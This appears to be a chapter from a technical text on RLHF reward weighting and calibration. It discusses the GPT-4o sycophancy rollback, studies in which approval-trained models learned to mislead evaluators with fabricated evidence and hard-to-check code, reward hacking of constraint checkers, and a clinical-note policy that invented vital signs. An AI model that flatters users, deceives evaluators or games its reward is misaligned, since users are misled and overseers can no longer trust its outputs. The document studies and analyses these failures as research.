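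Li and colleagues multiplied quality by diversity partly to avoid balancing their scales. Doubling either factor doubles every product, so the scales no longer affect how much each factor counts, but the zero points now do. Suppose one response scores 1 for quality and 1 for diversity, and another scores 2 for quality and 0.6 for diversity. Their products are 1 and 1.2, so the second wins. Adding 3 to both quality scores changes the products to 4 and 3, so the first wins. Since a reward model's zero is arbitrary, we can't tell from the scores which ranking is right.

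Weighting several rewards means deciding how much each one matters. A developer who normalises them makes that decision even without choosing any weights, because normalising scales each reward by its spread. The spread measures how much the current policy's responses differ on that reward, which is a poor guide to its importance. The decision is easy to overlook because equal spreads look like equal treatment.

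Suppose fifteen of the sixteen responses in a group receive a reward of 1, and the other receives 0 because it contains a fault. After normalisation, the penalty for the fault is 3.9, nearly four times the penalty for a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct. Because the rewards are the same, so is the penalty, whether the fault is a lethal error in a drug dose, for which 3.9 may still be too small, or a missing bracket, for which it is probably far too large.

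## When approval is the wrong criterion: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals, so it has to decide how much weight to give each one. In April 2025 it released an update to one of these models, GPT-4o, after adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Researchers call this unwanted approval-seeking sycophancy, and often test for it by checking whether a model goes along with a user's mistake.

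### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

For each update, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning. The reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

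Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's fixed test sets. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic by thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

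The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The two posts contain no results from these changes.

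### Weights or criterion

OpenAI offers two explanations, which it calls an early assessment. The first concerns the weights on the reward signals: the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The second concerns what one of the signals measures, since user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. OpenAI has not published the signals or their weights, but an invented example can show how the explanations differ.

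Suppose the total reward is the primary score plus w times the chance of a thumbs-up.

| Request | Response | Primary score | Chance of thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on my business plan | Points out a serious flaw | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Comment on my business plan | Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Write a short program | Plain code that runs | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Write a short program | Polished code that crashes | 0.8 | 0.3 |

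The thumbs signal helps with the program because it reveals a fault that the primary signal misses. The total is higher for the working code if w is above 0.2, and higher for the honest comment if w is below 1. A developer who has set w to 2 can therefore get both results by dividing the thumbs score by 4. Normalising the two signals would also implicitly set a relative weight, but that weight would not be guaranteed to fall between 0.2 and 1.

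Suppose the primary signal scores both comments on the business plan at 0.5. Any positive w then favours the praise, and a w of zero or less favours the code that crashes, so no choice of weights works for both users. Calibration doesn't help either, because the thumbs-up probabilities in the table may already be exactly right.

OpenAI said that the primary signal had previously restrained sycophancy, which suggests that its situation was closer to the first case. Restoring the old weighting of the signals would then have been enough to restore the old behaviour. But the thumbs signal would still favour praise, so the next change to the weights could bring the sycophancy back.

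The A/B test also indicates a fault in the criterion. It collected new approval data on the updated model's own responses, which is the right way to check whether a reward has mispredicted approval, and the results favoured the update. But the test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval was the wrong thing to measure.

However, user feedback after the full release contributed to OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model. People may have liked single responses but tired of the model over a weekend, or users in the A/B test may have differed from other users. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. To that extent, the short-term feedback also mispredicted users' later approval.

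### Evidence that raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters favoured responses that agreed with the user, using helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views, and fitted a regression to predict the rater's choice from these features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, roughly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

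All else equal, raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Matching those beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify a small preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that wins 56 per cent of comparisons scores only 0.24 points more than its rival. With β = 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the ratio of that response's probability to the rival's by about 124.

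In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They scored the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the error usually outscored the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The researchers had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 candidates and had not selected the corrections in this way, so these figures probably overstate how often ordinary flattery would outscore a correction.

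They also showed crowd workers the sycophantic replies alongside the explained corrections, and five workers judged each pair. The workers tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were not the people who held the mistaken beliefs.

Researchers instructed a language model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of 4,096 sampled replies (best-of-n sampling). For the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred truthful replies, the figure was about 25 per cent, so the samples often included a truthful reply that the reward model did not select. The same reward model selected truthful replies more often when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation.

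Choosing among an ordinary policy's responses by the reward model's scores reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. But two forms increased during reinforcement learning for Claude 2. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so reward models can't be the only cause.

### Training that raised approval but not correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a policy trained for approval can learn to get wrong answers accepted. They used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a language model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Thirty-five experienced readers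 evaluated the answers and ten students who knew Python evaluated the programs. All earned more for correct judgements.

For the questions, the team trained one policy with a reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

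| Before and after training | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than they would have by guessing. They were not making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

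The trained policies defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

The reward for programs predicted approval well. Its correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between correctness and those judgements was only 0.49. Making the reward predict approval even better would not have brought it closer to correctness.

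When Wen and colleagues trained on the answer keys instead, correctness rose, approval changed little or fell, and wrong outputs misled evaluators much less. This suggests that the approval-based rewards caused the damage, rather than the training method. The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and the study covered only these two tasks, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current assistants.

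### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found sycophancy in newer models, including when people ask for personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of them.

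They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would favour the sycophantic model. Rewarding people's willingness to return, one possible measure of long-term satisfaction, might also favour it, although the participants reported their intentions after a single conversation.

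*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, but every version with post-training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training includes imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, so this result alone doesn't show that approval was the cause.

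These studies measure different things, so their rates are not comparable. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five ways of measuring sycophancy and object that researchers do not test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Checking the trained model's own calibration may not reveal sycophancy. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, and its calibration error on ordinary questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could be due to chance.

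### Why accurate predictions of approval don't help

A reward model that predicts approval accurately can do more damage than one that doesn't. Suppose a user states a false belief, 90 per cent of raters approve of a response that agrees with it, and 70 per cent approve of one that corrects it. If the starting policy gives each response half the time and β = 0.1, accurate scores of 0.9 and 0.7 lead to an optimal policy that agrees with the user 88 per cent of the time. A reward model that mistakenly scored both responses 0.8 would leave the policy unchanged.

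Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for this effect. If p is the starting policy's probability of agreeing with the false belief, then under the ideal KL-penalised policy

change in probability of agreeing = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(score / β) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over the correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting policy almost always corrects the user, so a policy that holds firmly to the facts changes little.

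Under the formula, light training increases agreement if the agreeing responses have a higher average score than the others. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which average is higher, so it doesn't change whether agreement rises.

Under stronger training, a few extreme scores can matter more than the averages, and rescaling the scores can then change whether training raises or lowers the probability of agreeing. Suppose that every correction scores 0.5, while 90 per cent of the agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10 per cent score 3. The corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3. With β = 1 and p = 0.5, training still raises the probability of agreeing from 50 to 64 per cent, because the few high scores make up most of m₁. If all the scores are divided by 10, training lowers the probability to 49.6 per cent. So shrinking the scores can prevent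 an increase that comes from a few overrated responses, but when agreeing responses score higher on average, it only makes the increase smaller.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often this happens using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, increasing n in best-of-n sampling made sycophantic replies more common, and on the rest it made them less common.

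They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example with β = 1, a penalty of 0.57 would keep the probability of agreeing at 50 per cent. They prove that a penalty of the right size gives the policy that is closest to the result of ordinary training without being more sycophantic than the starting policy. But to apply the penalty, the developer needs to know which beliefs are false and which responses endorse them, and cannot recover either from the score. A policy could also learn to exploit mistakes in how those responses are detected.

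### The reply that better-informed raters would choose well

Someone might reply that approval is the wrong criterion only when it is uninformed. A user who knew about the flaw in the business plan would have given the praise a thumbs-down. The study by Sharma and colleagues offers some support for this view, because its crowd workers were better at choosing corrections when the misconceptions were easier, and so presumably easier for them to recognise.

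But asking better-informed people changes the criterion. A model that perfectly predicts approval from users who take the praise at face value will mispredict approval from people who have checked the plan wherever the two groups disagree. Suppose informed raters approve of the praise 30 per cent of the time and of the honest comment 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that scores the praise 0.9 and the comment 0.6 then ranks them in the wrong order, and the developer would have to retrain it.

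Developers also can't easily know how well informed the raters have to be. The evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues had relevant experience, the source passage or the means to run the program, and a financial reason to be right, yet training the model still made them less accurate. The task-specific reward model had even learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit. More time might help in other tasks, but a developer can find out only by comparing the raters' judgements with an independent standard of correctness. If "informed raters" means people who approve of the right answers, the reply is true by definition but doesn't help a developer find such raters.

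Who rates the responses may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. Nobody has tested this yet, but it applies to ChatGPT's thumbs signal, where users rate responses to their own messages. OpenAI's expert testers were closer to the informed raters described in the reply, and some of them noticed something was off. OpenAI then had to decide whether to give more weight to the testers' judgement or to users' approval, and no amount of approval data could have settled that.

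### When people want different things

Even well-informed raters can disagree because they have different needs. OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The paper calls a rater's income hidden context because it affects the rater's choices but the reward model never receives it.

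Suppose 80 per cent of customers gain 1 point from the other content and nothing from the grant information. The remaining 20 per cent gain 10 points from the grant information and nothing from the other content. The grant information is worth 2 points on average and the other content 0.8. But customers prefer the other content in 80 per cent of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it 1.39 higher. If the starting policy shows each equally often and β = 0.1, the ideal policy shows the grant information about once in a million replies.

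The reward model is perfectly calibrated, because it predicts that 80 per cent of customers will choose the other content and 80 per cent do. Its prediction and its calibration error of zero would be the same if all the customers had similar needs and each chose the other content four times in five. The reliability curve shows how often people choose a response, but not whether the same people are always in the minority.

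More comparisons wouldn't solve this. If low-income students gained 1 point from the grant information instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but the information's average value would fall to 0.2, below that of the other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank the options by their average value, even with unlimited data.

They show that when comparisons cover all pairs of options equally, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on raters with different preferences learns the ranking given by the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each one beats the others on average. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of its rivals 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, for an average of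 70 per cent, so the reward model ranks B first.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 40% | 58% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions here are wrong. Checking each pair would reveal this, but a reliability curve might not, because the last two predictions are similar enough to fall into the same bin, where the average prediction and the average outcome are both 80 per cent. Even a careful check would show only that the model fits badly, not that there are two groups of raters.

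The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the larger group in this example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40 per cent and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates that raters may be judging by different standards. They tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Bai and colleagues. In one version of the method, the response accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness and 77 per cent when it covered only harmlessness. When they combined the two sets without labelling which comparisons came from which, the response accounted for only 53 per cent, so the method detected the mixture.

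They also measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25 per cent of the time. In another version of the method, they scored each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, which heavily penalises any response that one group of raters might strongly dislike. This reduced the rate to 13 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

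Scoring responses this way can change their ranking because it uses disagreement that a single score leaves out. The developer still has to decide how to handle that disagreement. Caution is sensible when one group of raters considers a response dangerous, but in the college chatbot it could favour bland advice that nobody minds over the grant information that a minority of students badly need.

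## Relabelling with expert judgements: clinical notes, sycophancy and judge audits

When approval is the wrong criterion, developers can ask experts to label the quantity that matters. A doctor might rate a clinical note, or a fact-checker might verify an answer. Such labels cost too much for every response in training, so developers collect a few and use them to correct a cheaper score. How well this works depends on the form of the correction and on which responses the experts see.

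### What a new curve can repair

In the three-answer example, isotonic regression on the true values could only make the scores equal, so training did not change the policy. A correction that can reverse the order of the scores can replace 1, 2 and 3 with the true values, 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, training on these values raises the probability of the accurate answer from 0.70 to 0.88 and the expected true value from 0.65 to 0.87.

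Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, measured a similar difference on multiple-choice science questions. They combined a model that answers questions about images with an artificial reward that favoured the right answer at a rate they controlled. They chose the weight on this reward using 200 questions with known answers and tested the result on 4,041 others. Without negative weights, the best weight was zero for any reward that was at most about 40 per cent accurate, roughly the rate of guessing. With negative weights, the least accurate rewards became useful, because they usually favoured a wrong answer and so indicated which answer to avoid.

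Real reward models are rarely wrong so consistently. One that overrates agreeable answers may rank most other answers correctly, and reversing all its scores would make those rankings wrong.

No calibration curve can separate an accurate answer from a fabricated one with the same score. To tell them apart, the developer needs a model to evaluate the answers again, such as a retrained reward model or an LLM judge with new instructions.

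The labelled sample must also include the answers whose scores are too high. In the three-answer example, the fabricated answer makes up 5 per cent of the starting policy's responses, so a random sample of 20 responses has a 36 per cent chance of containing none. A developer who corrects the other two scores but leaves the fabricated answer's score at 3 will train on scores of 1, 0 and 3. The expected true value then falls to 0.28 with β = 1, and with β = 0.1 the policy fabricates almost every time.

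### How labels and training interact

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse which responses the experts should label. In their procedure, a developer samples responses from some chosen distribution, has experts label them, recalibrates the judge and then trains a policy on the recalibrated score. They measure the outcome by its regret. This is the shortfall from the ideal policy on the usual KL-penalised training goal, with the true value as the reward. They prove that

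regret ≤ coverage × recalibration error / (2β)

The recalibration error is the variance of the true value minus the recalibrated score, measured over the distribution from which responses are drawn for labelling. Variance ignores a constant error, which is appropriate because a constant error has no effect on training.

Coverage compares that distribution with the policies that training might produce. For each response, we divide its probability under such a policy by its probability of being sampled for labelling. Coverage is the largest of these ratios across all responses and all the ideal policies for scores between the recalibrated score and the true value. A coverage of 100 means that one of these policies produces some response 100 times as often as the experts would see it.

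The proof starts from the earlier result that a policy's shortfall on the training goal is β times its KL divergence from the ideal policy. If the score changes gradually from the recalibrated score to the true value, the ideal policy changes with it. The divergence equals 1/β² times a weighted sum of the error's variance under each policy along the way, with weights that add to one half. Each variance is at most the coverage times the error's variance under the labelling distribution, which gives the bound.

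In the earlier example of rare bad outputs, the starting policy wrote a bad output 1 per cent of the time, the judge scored bad outputs 1 instead of −1, and β was 0.1. If the experts label ordinary samples from that policy, the variance of the judge's error is only 0.04. But training makes the bad outputs about 100 times as common, so the coverage is about 100 and the bound is about 20. The actual regret is about 1.45, so the bound is loose, but it is large enough to reveal the danger. If half the labelled responses were bad outputs, the coverage would be 2. Five labels would then include at least one bad output 97 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for five ordinary samples.

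### Envelope sampling

The developer can't calculate the coverage in advance, because it depends on the unknown true value. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true value and the recalibrated score both lie within a limited distance of the judge's current score. For each response, they calculate the highest probability it could have after training on any score within that distance. They sample responses for labelling in proportion to these maximum probabilities, and call the resulting distribution the envelope.

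Sampling responses for labelling in proportion to their maximum probabilities gives the lowest possible worst-case coverage. For any labelling distribution, the worst-case coverage is the largest ratio of a response's maximum probability to its probability of being labelled. The average of these ratios, weighted by the labelling probabilities, is always the sum of the maximum probabilities, so the largest ratio can't be below that sum. Sampling in proportion to the maximum probabilities makes every ratio equal to it.

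If a policy trained against the current judge writes a response with probability s, the response's maximum probability is

s / (s + (1 − s) × exp(−σ / β))

where σ is the most that the judge could be underrating the response under the assumption. Suppose σ/β is 2. A response with s = 0.5 then has a maximum probability of 0.88, and one with s = 0.01 has a maximum of 0.07. The first figure is less than double the original probability and the second is seven times as high, so the envelope gives extra weight to responses that the trained policy rarely writes. To sample from it, the developer can train a trial policy against the current judge, draw responses from it and discard some of the more common ones.

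Envelope sampling can save many labels. Suppose there are K different bad outputs, and each label corrects the score of only one output. Finding nearly all of the bad outputs takes at least roughly K log K labels however the developer samples, and envelope sampling needs on the order of that many. Sampling from the starting policy takes about 100 times as many if that policy writes bad outputs 1 per cent of the time. These results depend on an assumption about the size of the judge's errors, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify it.

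### Eight labelled clinical notes

They tested the method on clinical notes. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. A larger one, Qwen3-8B, judged the notes for completeness, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine elements, including vital signs such as blood pressure and pulse.

In one transcript, the doctor says only that the vital signs look completely normal. The model's note records a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, none of which anyone had mentioned. The judge gave this note 18 points out of 18.

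The researchers used ratings by GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger language model, as the true value because they could not have physicians review thousands of notes. Terra gave the same note 0.5 out of 1 for quality and counted six invented vital signs. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rewrote the judge's scoring instructions using eight labelled notes. These were ordinary samples from the starting policy in one arm and envelope samples in the other. The researchers trained a policy with DPO on each new judge's rankings and repeated the whole procedure three times.

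| After 128 training updates | Untrained policy | Ordinary samples labelled | Envelope samples labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness, rated by the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The original judge scored the policy that invented more vital signs higher. Labels on ordinary samples did little to prevent these inventions. In one of the three repetitions, 13 of 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 15 of 64 when the researchers trained on the original judge.

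Both sets of new instructions told the judge to credit only information from the transcript, but differed in strictness. In the repetition whose instructions the paper prints, the version based on ordinary notes generally capped an element at 1 point if it contained a material false claim, and gave 0 points if the note had no vital signs. A note could therefore still gain a point by inventing vital signs. The version based on envelope notes gave 0 points for any invented set of figures.

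The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the 19.8 per cent figure runs from 4.7 to 42.2 per cent, and 26 of the 38 notes behind that figure came from one repetition. Envelope labels prevented the damage but hardly improved the notes, whose quality rose only from 0.651 to 0.658. After 32 updates the two arms had the same low rate of invention, so a check at that stage would have shown no difference.

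The improvement came from labelling the kind of note that training produces, and the special weighting of the envelope may not have mattered here. When the researchers labelled samples taken directly from a policy trained against the original judge, 1 note in 192 had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 4 for envelope samples and 29 for ordinary ones.

The weighting did matter in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The policy trained against the judge mostly produced the output it overrated most, so labelling the policy's samples left the other three uncorrected. Labelling samples from the trained policy can also fail if the judge underrates good responses, because training makes those responses rare.

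The experiment also inherits any mistakes GPT-5.6 Terra makes. If it prefers a style of note that doctors find misleading, recalibration will train the judge to prefer it too.

### Labels for a judge that rewards agreement

A second experiment used a judge with a deliberately misaligned criterion. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers instructed the judge to reward answers that validated the user's belief. They allowed only two answers, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the ideal policy exactly instead of training one. The true value was 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

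The starting policy had a short factual text to consult and gave the wrong answer 3.1 per cent of the time. Optimising the judge's score with β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7 per cent. The researchers then drew answers for labelling and replaced the judge's score for each with the true value.

The error rate was still 33.5 per cent after 256 draws from the starting policy, but 2.1 per cent after 256 draws from the envelope. About 97 per cent of the starting policy's answers were correct, so most of its labels went to answers that the judge had not overrated, whereas about half of the envelope's draws were wrong.

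The 58 questions gave 116 answers to label. Once all 116 had labels, the error rate fell to 0.06 per cent whichever distribution the answers came from. Collecting them all took an average of 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting policy. Drawing from the policy optimised against the judge worked nearly as well as drawing from the envelope, with an error rate of 4.8 per cent after 256 draws.

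These labels corrected the criterion because they recorded whether an answer was true. Labels that recorded whether users felt validated would have confirmed the judge's scores, whichever answers the researchers had labelled. The experiment is artificial in that each label corrected only its own answer. A retrained reward model could generalise from a few wrong answers to others, which would reduce the number of labels needed but might introduce new errors.

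### Auditing a judge on each policy

A developer who only wants to compare finished policies has an easier task, because no policy is being trained against the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calibrates a cheap judge on a small labelled sample, then checks the calibration separately for each policy.

The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies: a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a policy designed to give unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided reference labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

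The simplest version of their calibration is isotonic regression from the judge's score to the label. The other version first fits a smooth function of the score and the response's length to the labels, then applies isotonic regression to the ranking this function gives. This version can change which of two responses ranks higher. The length correction from Huang and colleagues had to assume that quality doesn't vary with length, but here the labels determine how much credit a long answer deserves.

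| Method | Typical error in a policy's average | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Two stages, with length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

The error figures leave out the unhelpful policy. Isotonic regression removed nearly three-quarters of the error in the averages but barely improved the ranking. Using length improved the ranking more, because it added information that the score lacked. The 95 per cent confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the reference value. After calibration, and with an allowance for the small number of labels, about 95 per cent of them did.

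To audit a policy, Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling about 50 to 200 of its responses and averaging the label minus the calibrated score. This average should be close to zero if the calibration still holds on average for that policy. With a calibration fitted to the first Llama model, three of the policies passed, but the calibrated scores overstated the unhelpful policy's quality by an average of 0.31. The prompts were the same for every policy, so a change in the responses caused this error.

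When a policy fails the audit, the procedure does not report that policy's average quality. The developer can then recalibrate on labels from that policy or rely on the expensive labels alone. Adding −0.31 to the estimate would correct the average, but the researchers advise against relying on this because any other errors would remain.

They say that the unhelpful policy's rank was still valid, because its corrected average of about 0.48 was well below the others' 0.75. But a corrected average of 0.48 implies an uncorrected one of 0.79, which would have put the unhelpful policy first. That ranking would have limited the share of correctly ordered pairs to 60 per cent, far below the 94.4 per cent they report. The policy probably came last in most runs, and one of the printed averages may be wrong. In general, a shift that affects only one policy can reverse a ranking if it is larger than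 the gap between the policies.

A small audit detects only large shifts. Suppose the differences between label and score have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the audit uses 100 labels. The standard error is then 0.025, so a shift of 0.31 would be obvious, but a shift of 0.03 would usually go undetected. A shift of 0.03 could still reverse the order of two policies whose true averages differ by 0.02.

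Landesberg and Narayan also note that the audit tests only the average, so errors can cancel. They suggest a stricter audit that checks the average difference within each tenth of the score range. This would still miss errors that cancel at every score, as in the earlier example of confident and hesitant responses. A policy trained on such a score would learn to sound confident, and the score would fail the audit only after training had changed the mix of answers. A developer who trains on a calibrated score therefore has to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

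The calibration also depends on the mix of cases in the labelled sample. In a separate test on pairs of Arena responses, the first response won about 51 per cent of the time. When the researchers calibrated on samples where it won 30 or 70 per cent of the time, the estimates were off by −0.14 and 0.14 respectively. An older method, which estimates how often a yes-or-no judge errs on each kind of case, had almost no bias under these shifts, but its errors were larger when the labelled sample had the same mix as the test data.

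### A health score calibrated for cost

The same fault has affected decisions about people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that a US hospital used to select patients for extra care. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

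The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At any given score, the two groups later had similar costs, so the score was well calibrated for cost in both. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to it. The researchers estimated that closing the gap in health at the threshold would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

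The researchers trained new models on the same kind of records with different labels. More cost data would only have confirmed the score, and no single curve from predicted cost to illness could have separated patients with the same predicted cost. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the score's manufacturer on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent.

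The hospital's score needed only the right label, because the records already covered the kinds of patient it ranked, and ranking them didn't create new kinds. The clinical-note judge needed labels that measured the right quantity and also examples of the notes that training would make common, because training a language model creates new kinds of response.

### Adding a missing aim without new labels

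A developer can sometimes supply the missing information without asking experts. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, study rewards from programs that check whether a response meets a stated constraint, such as containing exactly five numbers. The programs can do this reliably, but they don't check whether the response answers the user's request. DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number constraint with "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". LLM judges rated this response 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

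The researchers trained five small models on the programs' verdicts. On average, the share of constraints they met rose from 27.0 to 44.9 per cent, while the quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The researchers then added a bonus based on the probability the starting policy assigns to a response given only the request. Simply rewarding higher probability led to repeated phrases, so they set limits for each prompt. The lower limit is the probability of the starting policy's answer to the request with the constraint, and the upper limit is the probability of its answer to the request without the constraint. A response that meets at least one constraint earns the bonus if its probability falls between the limits, and any response above the upper limit earns no reward. With this reward, the models met 34.6 per cent of constraints and quality was 4.6.

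This method needs no new labels because it assumes that the starting policy already answers requests well. It would probably not have helped with the clinical notes, since language models assign high probability to text such as a blood pressure of 120/80.
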